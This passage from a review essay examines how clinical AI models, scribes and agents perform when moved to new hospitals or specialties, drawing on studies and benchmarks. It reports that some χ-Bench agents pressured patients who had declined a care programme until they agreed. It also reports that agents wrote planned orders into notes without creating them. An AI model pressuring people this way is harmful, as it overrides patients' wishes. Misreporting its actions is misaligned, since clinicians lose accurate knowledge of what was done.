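| Readmission | General inpatients, Lucerne, Switzerland | 23,116 | 0.69 (0.67–0.70) |
| Readmission | Cancer patients, University of Pennsylvania | 1,289 | 0.69 (0.64–0.75) |
| Readmission | Patients on home intravenous antibiotics, Duke | 467 | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
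| End of life | Adults aged 65 or over, southeastern US | 215,731 | 0.82 (0.81–0.82) |
| End of life | Metastatic cancer, Stanford | 1,283 | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) |
| End of life | Inpatients with cancer, Northwestern | 871 | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) |

In most of these comparisons, both the hospital and the patient group differ. Stanford's patients had a different illness from the older adults in the Southeast, but their hospital, its records and its doctors were different too, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.82 to 0.73 is due to cancer. The Northwestern study also used a different outcome, whether patients would die within six months.

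Duke supplied both general inpatients and patients on home antibiotics, which makes the readmission results easier to interpret. The model did almost as well in Switzerland as in Duke's general wards, but it was no better than guessing (0.51) among Duke's home-antibiotic patients. Changing the patients seems to have mattered much more here than changing the country. A likely reason is that the home-antibiotic patients all had serious infections and long courses of treatment, so the usual signs of high risk applied to nearly all of them. The true figure could be somewhat better than 0.51, because this is one study and only about 94 of the 467 patients were readmitted.

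A model does not always perform worse in a narrower group of patients. At the University of Michigan, Epic's deterioration index had an AUROC of 0.80 both in 607 patients with COVID-19 and in 21,740 other inpatients, although about 21% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of the others. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the review because both groups were at the same hospital.

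A threshold can be as hard to share between specialties as between hospitals. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life index identified 23% of deaths among the older adults and 63% among the patients with metastatic cancer. Per 1,000 older adults, it would flag about 28, of whom 6 would die within the year, and miss 21 other deaths. Per 1,000 patients with metastatic cancer, it would flag about 380, of whom roughly 145 would die. The PPV was higher in the cancer group (38% against 22%), despite a lower AUROC, because death was much more common in that group.

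If a hospital uses the flag to prompt conversations about end-of-life wishes, primary care doctors would have few of them, most with people who live longer than a year. Oncologists would have many, but they could reasonably skip the score and have the conversation with every patient who has metastatic cancer. A single hospital-wide threshold would suit neither group very well.

### AI note-writing by specialty

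AI scribes, the software behind ambient documentation, are used in so many specialties that they allow a more direct comparison. The best-designed study, a randomised trial called *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the usual method. It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which could easily be chance. Doctors using either scribe reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

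The trial is good evidence that scribes save a little time or none, depending on the product. It was too small to compare specialties, because splitting 238 doctors among three groups and 14 specialties leaves an average of fewer than six doctors per specialty in each group. Doctors also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which limited the time the scribes could save.

The strongest evidence on differences between specialties comes from a larger study without random assignment. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom got a scribe. It compared changes in working time between the clinicians who got a scribe and colleagues who didn't, over the same months. All times in the table are per eight hours of scheduled patient care.

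| | Primary care | Medical specialties | Surgical specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with a scribe | 509 | 1,080 | 220 |
| Time on notes beforehand | 181 minutes | 157 minutes | 125 minutes |
| Time saved on notes | 26.9 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.1–31.7 | 9.9–15.1 | 1.2–12.8 |
| Saving as a share of earlier time | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| Extra visits per week | 0.18 (could be chance) | 0.67 | 0.37 (could be chance) |

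Primary care clinicians saved about twice as much time as those in medical specialties. The difference was 14.4 minutes, about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between medical and surgical specialties was 5.5 minutes, or 1.7 standard errors, and could well be due to chance. Primary care clinicians saved more partly because they had more notes to write, but they also saved a larger share of their time.

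Which specialty benefits most depends on how success is measured. Clinicians in medical specialties saw about two extra patients every three weeks, while the increase in primary care was too small to distinguish from zero. A manager buying scribes to shorten doctors' days would start with primary care, but one who wanted more appointments might start elsewhere.

Some of the gap may come from who works in each specialty and how often they use the scribe. Women saved 19.9 minutes and men 10.8. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 for the others. Rotenstein and colleagues analysed each of these characteristics separately, so if primary care had more women or more frequent users, part of its advantage would be due to that rather than to the specialty. At four of the five centres, clinicians also chose whether to have a scribe, and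 the most eager may have been those with the most to gain.

Use of the same tool can vary widely within one specialty. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. The 100 doctors who handled them chose at each visit whether to use DAX, an AI scribe. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the scribe saved 72.6 seconds per visit, about 28% of the time a typical note takes. But doctors used it in 40% of video visits and only 10% of visits in the main treatment rooms, and they used it less for sicker patients. The study left out most patients who needed resuscitation.

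Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save 24 minutes. At the actual usage rate of 18.2%, the doctor would save about four and a half minutes. When doctors used the scribe, they spent 9 more seconds per visit on notes after their shift.

DAX's 28% saving in emergency medicine, compared with almost none in the randomised trial's outpatient clinics, may not be due to the difference in specialty. The Stanford study counted only visits in which the doctor used the scribe, while the trial apparently counted all visits. Doctors in the trial used DAX in a third of visits, so a 28% saving in those visits would have meant an overall saving of about 9%, just within the trial's margin of error. Stanford's doctors may also have picked the visits that suited the scribe.

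Smaller studies of a few other specialties don't change these findings much. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* includes a group of 12 dermatologists whose time on notes fell by 22%, from 90 to 70 minutes a day. A pilot in palliative medicine, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, had mixed results and was too small to be conclusive. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care staff cut their time on notes by 69% in simulated visits, compared with the 15% that Rotenstein and colleagues found in real clinics. This difference between simulated and real visits is larger than any difference between specialties in these studies.

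### Why cardiologists liked the notes less

Time savings do not measure the quality of the notes. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) asked 16 specialists at a US veterans' health centre to examine actors playing patients. Two ambient scribes recorded every visit, and the specialists rated the notes out of 50. Neurologists gave an average of about 42, gastroenterologists 37, cancer and blood specialists 35, and cardiologists 32. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and with only four doctors per specialty, one harsh rater could have lowered a group's average.

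Neurologists said their visits are mostly discussion, so a scribe captures most of what matters and lets them watch the patient instead of the screen. Cardiologists build their notes around earlier heart scans and blood tests, which nobody mentions aloud in full. Neither scribe had access to the patient's record, so this material was missing from the notes. One cardiologist thought the scribe would create more work.

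Other complaints came from how each specialty reasons. A neurologist objected that the scribes wrote down one firm diagnosis, multiple sclerosis, when the doctor was considering several possibilities and had no test to decide between them. A cancer specialist found "none" under allergies although nobody had asked about them, which could be dangerous if the next doctor relied on it. Doctors had to say examination findings aloud to get them into the note, and one gastroenterologist felt this made the visit robotic.

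None of the 16 was a psychiatrist, but two of these problems would probably be worse in psychiatry. Diagnoses there are often tentative, and one presented as certain could follow a patient for years. One cardiologist also worried that patients would hold back personal details, such as time in prison, if they knew a machine was recording. Psychiatrists need such details more often than cardiologists do.

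### Do language models know some specialties better than others?

An agent could also fail in a new specialty because its language model contains less information about that branch of medicine. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this, covering 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines in 24 specialties. For each recommendation, the researchers generated a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient. They tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025.

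In the first task, the models read the conversation and had to recognise the recommendation in it. They did so in 71% to 90% of cases. The variance between specialties was at most 0.0033, so a typical specialty was within about six percentage points of the average. This suggests that the models had no large weakness in any specialty.

In the second task, which is closer to clinical work, the model had to continue the conversation after the researchers cut it off just before the clinician gave the advice. Here the models followed the guideline in only 22% to 63% of cases, and specialties did differ. For every model, the chance of seeing such differences by luck was below one in 100 million, though with so many recommendations even trivial gaps would pass that test. Some of the gaps were not trivial. GPT-5, the best model, followed 63% of recommendations overall but less than 55% in radiology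 and in thoracic surgery. Preventive medicine had the highest average.

So the variation between specialties is small for recognising guidelines, but not for following them. This fits the idea that standard decisions are easier to automate, since much of preventive medicine is general advice that changes little from patient to patient. However, lenient grading may exaggerate the pattern. Another language model graded the answers, and in one case it accepted a vague mention of immunotherapy when the guideline recommended a specific drug. Such leniency probably raises scores most where general advice is enough.

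Agents that work in a patient's record have so far shown no clear differences in performance between specialties. *PhysicianBench*, the test based on real consultations, divides its 100 cases into eight specialty groups of 6 to 18 cases. Each agent tried every case three times, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26% to 39% of its attempts, depending on the group. A chi-square test, which compares this spread with what chance alone would produce, gives 3.0 on 7 degrees of freedom, or a p-value of about 0.9. This means that an agent with the same skill in every group would usually show a wider spread.

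GPT-5.5's results look more uneven, ranging from 29% in kidney and urinary medicine to nearly 60% in endocrinology, the treatment of hormone disorders. But these groups have only 8 and 13 cases, and the three attempts at each case are not independent tests. If each case counts as one test, a 30-point gap between two groups this small would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Such a gap is even more likely here because these are the highest and lowest of eight groups. Endocrinology, GPT-5.5's best group, was also Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst, at 10%. If the specialty itself made cases easy or hard for agents, the two models' results would probably follow a more similar pattern.

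The type of task may matter more than the specialty. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44% of attempts at interpreting results and 21% of attempts at planning treatment. Most of the other models also did worse at planning, though this is tentative because the two task types had only 13 and 27 cases. An agent that does well in a specialty with many diagnostic questions might do badly in one that mostly involves managing long courses of treatment, even if it knows both subjects equally well.

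These results support the view that general models will narrow the gaps between specialties. GPT-5 followed guidelines more often than DeepSeek-R1 in all 24 specialties, and GPT-5.5 led in seven of the eight groups in PhysicianBench. In the study by Tan and colleagues, models built for medicine did not consistently outperform general ones. The medical model Baichuan-M2 followed 49% of recommendations, compared with 46% for a general model of the same size, but Huatuo-o1, also a medical model, followed 30%, compared with 37% for a smaller general model. A hospital therefore has little reason to choose a separate language model for each specialty.

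But a model can improve in every specialty without narrowing the gaps between them, and neither study shows the gaps narrowing. Both studies also give the model text or structured records in every specialty, which removes many of the differences that cause trouble in practice. A more knowledgeable model would still have written a poor cardiology note in the veterans' simulation, because it would not have had the patient's earlier heart scans.

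## What more can go wrong when an AI agent is moved?

A sepsis score needs the right data and a sensible threshold, and it does nothing after raising an alert. An agent also searches the record, places orders and writes notes, and each of these steps depends on how the hospital works.

Suppose an intensive care unit has an agent that keeps patients' potassium in range. It reads the latest result, checks how well the kidneys are working, orders a dose and schedules another blood test. At a second hospital, the EHR may let outside programs read results but not place orders, or the hospital may require a doctor to sign the agent's orders. The agent also needs a rule for when to stop and call someone. The first hospital may want that call after two doses fail to raise the level, and the second after one. The agent also has to know what other people will do. If nurses at the second hospital already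 give potassium under a standing order, the agent's order could give the patient a double dose, even though it read the record correctly and its medical reasoning was sound.

### The agent's task as a decision process

Researchers often describe such work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation. *PhysicianBench*, the test based on real consultations, defines its tasks this way. The model has five parts:

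- The state is everything that is true at a given moment, including the patient's condition, the full record and any orders in progress.
- An observation is the part of the state that the agent gets to see, such as the result of one search.
- An action is something the agent can do, such as run a search, place an order or call a doctor.
- The transition rule gives the chance of each possible next state after an action.
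- The reward is the score for the finished task, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The agent's policy is its way of choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far. Its chance of success at a hospital h is then:

success at h = sum over all courses of events of (chance of that course at h under the policy × reward for it at h)

A course of events runs from the first step of the task to the last. Only the policy moves with the agent, and the new hospital supplies everything else in the formula. The table shows how this could go wrong for the potassium agent.

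| Part of the process | Hospital A | Hospital B | What the unchanged agent does at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Laboratory and bedside results share one code | Bedside results have their own code | Misses the newest result and acts on an older one |
| Actions | Software may place the order | Software may only send a message | Notes that it has ordered potassium when no order exists |
| Consequences | Nobody gives potassium without an order | Nurses give it under a standing order | Causes a double dose |
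| Measure of success | Potassium above 4.5 | Potassium above 3.6 | Treats patients whom B would leave alone |

The first kind of difference is a form of dataset shift, which can degrade a prediction model's performance. With an agent, an early mistake also affects later steps, because an unnecessary order it places becomes part of the record it reads at the next step.

In their survey of medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat the hospital's tools, data and interfaces as a component separate from the agent. They argue that neither better reasoning nor more agents can make up for a database that the agent cannot reach. This is clearly true, so a hospital cannot judge an agent by its language model alone.

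Tests differ in how much of the process they include. In PhysicianBench, ordering a drug only adds the order to the record. No pharmacist questions the dose, and no nurse gives the drug. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the process. It has several roles, each with its own tools and its own view of the case, and the agent cannot undo a handoff from one role to the next.

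### How small errors add up over 27 steps

PhysicianBench's tasks need 27 tool calls on average. If an agent gets each of 27 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another, the share of tasks it completes is:

0.99²⁷ ≈ 76%

Now suppose that three of the steps depend on local rules, such as which drugs are on the formulary, and that the agent's reliability on those three falls to 80% at a new hospital:

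0.99²⁴ × 0.80³ ≈ 0.79 × 0.51 ≈ 40%

The success rate falls by almost half, although the agent is as reliable as before on 24 of the 27 steps. Even with a better general model that never made a mistake on those 24 steps, the agent would complete only 51% of tasks, because the three local steps would still go wrong as often.

*χ-Bench* has a real example of such dependence. Its agents can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and medical policy. When the researchers removed the part on procedures, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in reviewing requests for an insurer fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. The benchmark's other two kinds of task did not show this pattern.

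The 40% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the three local steps all rely on the same rule, they succeed or fail together. If the agent knows that rule in 80% of cases, overall success is 0.79 × 0.80, or about 63%. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts.

Agents' failures seem to cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5.5 had the best result in PhysicianBench, completing 46.3% of its attempts. An agent that was 97.2% reliable on each of 27 equally important steps would achieve the same rate. If every attempt at every task had the same 46.3% chance, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded three times out of three on about 10% of tasks, but it did so on 28%. So it could do some tasks fairly reliably and tended to fail repeatedly at others. A local rule the agent doesn't know would probably cause repeated failures, and running the agent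 again would not help much.

### What the current benchmarks test

An early benchmark, *MedAgentBench* (2025), gave 12 models 300 tasks in a simulated EHR with 100 patients. Most were single operations, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Later benchmarks have longer tasks, so their lower scores do not mean agents have become worse.

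χ-Bench covers 75 administrative tasks in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications. In some, the agent works for a hospital and asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In others, it reviews such requests for the insurer, or contacts patients and writes care plans for them. Stanford University's *HealthAdminBench* has 135 tasks of a similar kind, but the agent has to operate web pages as an office worker would. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, ask agents to audit past care in 750 cases, for example by checking whether staff followed a protocol. The agent can answer yes, no, that the record lacks the necessary data, or that the case is medically ambiguous.

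| Benchmark | Type of work | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedAgentBench* | Single operations in a record | 70% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |
| *PhysicianBench* | Consultations, with orders and notes | 46.3% | GPT-5.5 |
| *χ-Bench* | Insurance approvals and care plans | 28.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| *HealthAdminBench* | Insurance paperwork and equipment orders on web pages | 51.9% | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
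| *CliniCARE-Bench* | Audits of past care | 76.1% | Best of 16 systems |

Most of these scores are at least six months old, and the models have improved since. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, set a new record on χ-Bench with Claude Opus 4.8, so the best score there is now above 28.0%. Newer models would probably raise most of the other scores too.

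The details of how agents fail are more useful than the rankings to a hospital that may move an agent, because they show which parts of the decision process matter most.

### What the agent can see

HealthAdminBench has the clearest evidence that an agent's performance depends on how it observes a web page. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% when it saw each page as a picture and 51.9% when it received the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's buttons and fields. Steel.dev's score tracker, *HealthAdminBench*, concludes that such differences in setup affect results more than the choice of model does. It also reports that some agents passed 90% with prompts written for each specific task, so much of the difficulty may come from not knowing how a particular website works.

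A hospital that can give an agent only pictures of the screen might therefore get far worse results than the hospital that recommended the agent. Results also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 completed 5.9% of the tasks in the benchmark's standard setup and 26.7% in OpenAI's own software for operating a computer.

Agents can also misread how pieces of a record fit together. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 126 tasks that involve analysing one patient's data, often alongside a comparison group. The data include notes, X-rays and heart recordings, sometimes from several admissions. The best system, GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, got the right answer in 54.0% of tasks, but it both got the right answer and passed every check on the method in only 29.4% of tasks.

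In ten setups that used two other models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, 89% of submissions for tasks that did not involve prediction had the right patient, but only 6% also had the right admission, intensive care stay or scan. Some agents attached the same chest X-ray to more than one admission.

The 6% partly reflects ClinLens's design, which deliberately includes many tasks that earlier agents found hard. Some scans also came without an admission number, so the agent had to work out from other details which admission they belonged to. An agent would avoid much of this work at a hospital whose software stores the number with every scan. If it had always relied on that number, it could fail at a hospital whose software doesn't store it, even if its medical knowledge was excellent.

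### What happens after the agent acts

When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action in PhysicianBench, the most common reason was that they had written the correct action in their note but never created the order. How much harm this does depends on the hospital. If the missing order is for a test, the patient will probably still get it where a nurse reads every plan and enters any missing orders, but may be left waiting where staff assume that the software has already placed the order.

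Other people's decisions are harder to simulate. In most χ-Bench tasks, an agent deals with a simulated counterpart. When one GPT-5.5 agent acted for the hospital and another for the insurer on 23 of the approval requests, success fell from 30.4% to zero.

Part of this fall is arithmetic, because a run now counted only if both agents passed. GPT-5.5 had passed 32% of the insurer's tasks alone. If two agents with success rates of 30.4% and 32% worked independently, both would pass about 10% of the time, and the chance of no success in 23 attempts would be about one in ten. But the agents also failed to work together. In 18 cases, the insurer's medical director never reached a decision. Five cases required a conversation between the hospital's doctor and the insurer's doctor, but no agent asked for one.

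The way a hospital hands out work can matter just as much. When the researchers gave two agents 25 cases in one session instead of one at a time, average success fell from between 21% and 24% to about 4%. The agents tended to open many cases, save partial work and leave most cases unfinished. Two hospitals could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent if one gives it a single request at a time and the other gives it the whole morning's queue.

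### When the agent should stop

An agent that cannot settle a question should usually pass it to a person, but hospitals will reasonably differ on when. The agent can ask often on a ward with a pharmacist on duty all night, but in a small hospital the same questions might wake the only doctor on call.

Agents currently err towards giving a definite answer. All 16 systems in CliniCARE-Bench gave a definite verdict in cases that called for an indeterminate one at a higher rate than they held back in cases with a clear answer. This excess probably varies between hospitals, because the share of cases with missing data depends on how well each hospital keeps its records, and that makes it harder to allow for.

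χ-Bench found errors in both directions. About 16% of failed runs ended with the agent stuck, out of time, closing the case too early or refusing to act. In another 337 runs, or 5.7% of failures, an agent contacted a patient who declined to join a care programme, then kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient agreed. The agent had moved the case forward, but a nurse who did the same would be ignoring the patient's wishes. A hospital that measured only enrolment would count such a run as a success.

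### Whose standard the score uses

*PhysicianBench* describes one task in enough detail to show how a local standard can affect an agent's score. A patient whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol reports fatigue, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to decide whether the current hormone dose is high enough, suggest a new one and write a plan. One of the six checks requires the agent to create a referral to a cardiologist for the blood pressure. In the published run, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checks.

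An agent could reasonably leave out the referral at a hospital where the hormone specialist would first check whether a higher dose solved the problem. PhysicianBench would still mark the task as failed, because the agent must pass every check. Conversely, an agent could score well by making referrals that the new hospital considers unnecessary or has a six-month waiting list for.

CliniCARE-Bench avoids some of this by using a fixed set of published standards, such as Medicare's rules on sepsis care. That makes its scores fairer to compare, but it also makes a high score weak evidence that an agent can follow a hospital's own protocol.

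An agent can reach a correct verdict through a shortcut that works in one hospital's records but may fail in another's, as it did for the X-ray networks that learned to recognise the hospital. Chatrath and colleagues listed shortcuts that an agent must not take in each kind of audit. When they counted only correct verdicts reached without these shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. The lower scores are probably the better guide to how an agent would do elsewhere.

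### One simulated hospital is a sample of one

Much of what researchers know about agents working with patient records comes from two American institutions. PhysicianBench uses records from Stanford. CliniCARE-Bench and ClinLens both use MIMIC-IV, a research database from one Boston medical centre. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests agents that deal with a doctor, a patient and a record at once, also uses MIMIC-IV.

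A high score in one of these tests shows that an agent can search a long record through a standard interface, combine what it finds and carry out the right action. Most hospitals need those skills, and an agent without them would be unlikely to do well anywhere. However, the score does not measure how much the agent's success varies between hospitals, and adding more tasks from the same hospital does not solve this.

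Suppose an agent completes about half of its tasks, and its true success rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher tests it on 100 tasks at one hospital, which adds a sampling error of 5 points. The uncertainty in using that result to predict success at another hospital combines the sampling error with the peculiarities of both hospitals:

√(5² + 10² + 10²) = 15 points

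With 10,000 tasks from the first hospital, the sampling error falls to 0.5 points, but the total only falls to about 14. If the researcher instead spreads the original 100 tasks evenly over ten hospitals, the peculiarities of the tested hospitals partly cancel out:

√(5² + 10²/10 + 10²) ≈ 12 points

Results on a hundred tasks from ten hospitals would predict an agent's success at an eleventh better than results on 10,000 tasks from one. They would also help show whether the 10 points I assumed here are realistic, which a test at a single hospital cannot do.

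### Agents moved between two simulated hospitals

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ClinVerse*, moved agents between two simulated hospitals. In both, an agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. ClinVerse has 150,000 cases built from hospital records, while the other simulator, AIHospital, has 506 cases from the web.

The researchers adapted agents based on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, by letting them practise and keep either a memory of past cases or a set of written lessons, depending on the method. The model itself did not change. The table shows how much practice at each site changed the share of patients in ClinVerse whose diagnosis fell into the right broad category. Without practice, the share was 26%.

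| Method | After practice in ClinVerse | After practice in AIHospital |
|---|---|---|
| MemRL | +5.4 points | −1.6 points |
| SkillRL | +1.6 points | +0.4 points |
| MedAgent-Zero | +3.2 points | −7.0 points |

All three methods helped when the agent practised where it would later work. When it practised elsewhere, two made its performance worse and one had little effect. Scores varied by two to four points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but MedAgent-Zero's seven-point drop is probably real.

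MedAgent-Zero also made the agent much less thorough. The share of available test results that it obtained fell from 41% to about 25%, regardless of where it had practised. Its diagnoses still improved with lessons from ClinVerse, but it was wrong more often with lessons from AIHospital. The agent may have learned to rely on experience instead of tests, which helps only if the experience fits the patients.

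Moving agents in the other direction worked better. The researchers adapted agents in ClinVerse with six methods and tested them in AIHospital. All six methods raised the agents' F1 score, which combines the share of correct diagnoses an agent finds with the share of its diagnoses that are correct, from 23.3 without practice to between 23.6 and 31.7. However, consultation quality, as rated by another language model, fell for four of the six. The two methods with the largest gains in diagnosis also had the largest losses in quality, so whether their training carried over depends on which result a hospital cares about.

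The ClinVerse paper cites the poor results from AIHospital as support for its simulator's design. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the agents had less practice in AIHospital, where they had only 406 cases to learn from. The methods in the table drew on 5,000 practice consultations in ClinVerse.

The two simulators also treat missing tests differently. If an agent in AIHospital orders a test that the original patient never had, the simulator may answer that the result is unavailable or normal. The agent could infer that the patient's real doctors saw no need for the test. ClinVerse returns a predicted result instead. When the researchers replaced these predictions with blanks, the share of diagnoses in the right category rose from 35.6% to 39.2%, possibly because the agents were using the blanks as clues. Such clues would mislead an agent at a hospital that tests everyone,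 just as routine lactate tests can mislead a sepsis model.

What an agent has learned may not suit a new model either. Experience collected by Qwen3-32B lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, by 8 points on the same measure, but made little difference to the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna. A hospital that replaces the model inside its agent may therefore have to discard some of what the agent has learned.

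### Agents moved to a new interface

In a different kind of move, ClinLens connected five biomedical agents built by other teams to its own data and submission rules. All five used GPT-5.6-Luna, so differences between them came from the software around the model.

| Agent | Runs that produced an accepted submission | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 87.4% | 11.9% |
| BioMedAgent | 52.4% | 10.3% |
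| BixBench | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| BioMaster | 0.8% | 0% |
| Biomni | 0% | 0% |

Biomni never produced an accepted submission, and BioMaster produced only one in 126 tasks, so we can learn almost nothing from their scores about how well they analyse medical data. The same model got 15.0% of answers right in Codex and 21.3% in Claude Code, two general tools for programmers, so their biomedical design gave Biomni and BioMaster no advantage here.

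Zhu, Liu and colleagues rightly warn that connecting the agents meant changing their inputs and outputs, so the results do not measure how well the original agents work in their own settings. But a hospital that buys an agent from elsewhere has to connect it to local software in much the same way. EHRAgent would worry a hospital more than an agent that produces nothing, which is easy to notice, because EHRAgent usually gave an answer in the required form and that answer was usually wrong.

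No published test seems to change only the hospital while keeping the agent, the patients and the task the same. ClinVerse and AIHospital differ in their patients, their handling of missing tests and their scoring, so comparing them can't show which difference caused an agent to fail. HealthAdminBench comes closer by changing only what the agent sees, but both versions belong to the same imaginary hospital. Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily in a simulator by using the same patients several times and changing one thing in each run, such as the formulary, the agent's permission to place orders, or whether a nurse has already given the potassium.

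## Can an agent be adapted to a new hospital by giving it the local rules?

Doctors often change hospitals, and they start work after getting a login, a folder of protocols and a few days of induction. Most of medicine is the same everywhere, and they can learn the rest from the folder or a colleague. A general language model also knows a great deal of medicine, and it can read the folder in minutes. If an agent fails at a new hospital because it doesn't know the local rules, giving it the rules should solve the problem.

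This argument has considerable merit. In the earlier 27-step example, three steps that depended on local rules cut an agent's success rate by almost half. Documents that made those steps 99% reliable again would restore the original success rate. At the invented Hospital C, an agent could choose correctly between ceftriaxone and ertapenem if given the resistance table, the formulary and the laboratory's opening hours. Current models can also use such documents, as GPT-5.5 did with the procedures in χ-Bench's handbook.

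### What models know without the local rules

A hospital could skip this work if models already knew its rules. *GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models know national antibiotic guidelines, which each country bases partly on resistance in its own bacteria. The models received 24 short cases, such as a sore throat or a urinary infection, and were told whether the patient was in the US, Ireland, the UK or Norway. Half the cases needed an antibiotic. One general practitioner (GP) from each country answered the same cases. The table gives averages across the six models and across the four GPs.

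| | Models, US | Models, Ireland | Models, UK | Models, Norway | GPs, own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Right antibiotic | 85% | 83% | 71% | 56% | 73% |
| Right dose and duration | 40% | 18% | 31% | 6% | 56% |
| Right guideline cited | 73% | 20% | 60% | 8% | 100% |

The models diagnosed equally well for every country but were much worse at applying Norway's rules. Each model cited the right Norwegian guideline in at most 3 of the 24 cases (0% to 13%). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models choose antibiotics about as well as GPs in every country, but their figures for Norway don't support this. The gap in dosing was even larger. For the same patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the dose and duration right in 92% of the British cases that needed an antibiotic and 8% of the Norwegian ones. The models nearly always cited some guideline,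 so a doctor could not tell from the form of an answer that it followed the wrong country's rules.

The test was small, with 12 antibiotic cases and one GP per country, and every question was in English. It used models from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models, which would probably do better, especially if they could search the web. The large guideline study by Tan and colleagues included newer models but did not test whether they can tell one country's rules from another's.

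*CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 63 clinical concepts, from vital signs to sepsis, as defined in a research database from one Boston hospital. The models could query the patients' records but did not receive the definitions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 53% of questions correctly. It got 58% right for the simplest concepts and 41% for composite concepts such as sepsis, which are defined using several other concepts. Because it made many errors even on the simplest concepts, missing definitions can explain only some of its errors. Still, a hospital can't assume that a 2026 model will apply its definition of sepsis without being given it.

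### Ways to supply the rules

Hospitals can give an agent local rules in several ways. Where each method stores the rules determines how easily staff can change them later.

| Method | Where the local rule ends up | What staff do when the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | In documents that the agent searches | Replace the document |
| Fine-tuning | Inside the model | Collect new examples and train again |
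| Skills | In short written lessons outside the model | Rewrite the lesson or let the agent practise again |
| Code | In small programs that the agent runs | Edit and recheck the program |
| Prescribing patterns | In counts of past prescriptions | Wait until new prescriptions outnumber the old |

### Looking up the protocol

Retrieval comes closest to handing a new doctor the folder. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, built a system around the antibiotic guide of one hospital, the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. It works in four steps:

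1. The developers divide the guide into 249 passages of up to about 1,000 characters.
2. A program turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a doctor asks a question, the same program turns the question into a vector and finds the passages with the most similar vectors.
4. A language model, GPT-4, reads those passages along with the question and writes an answer that names the protocol.

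The system measures how similar two vectors A and B are by the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about pneumonia has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a passage on pneumonia has (0.8, 0.6), and a passage on skin infections has (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 for both passages. The pneumonia passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the skin passage scores 0.6, so the system retrieves the pneumonia passage.

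Twenty doctors tried the system on ten simulated cases and returned 120 responses. The system retrieved a protocol in 100 of them, and 71% of those were correct, so it was right in about 59% of all responses. Morales and colleagues attribute the wrong antibiotic advice mainly to failures to find the right protocol. The system found no protocol in 20 responses and was wrong in about 29 others, perhaps because it had often retrieved the wrong protocol. The doctors still gave it a median usability score of 82 out of 100, so a hospital should not take its doctors' approval as a sign that the system is finding the right rules.

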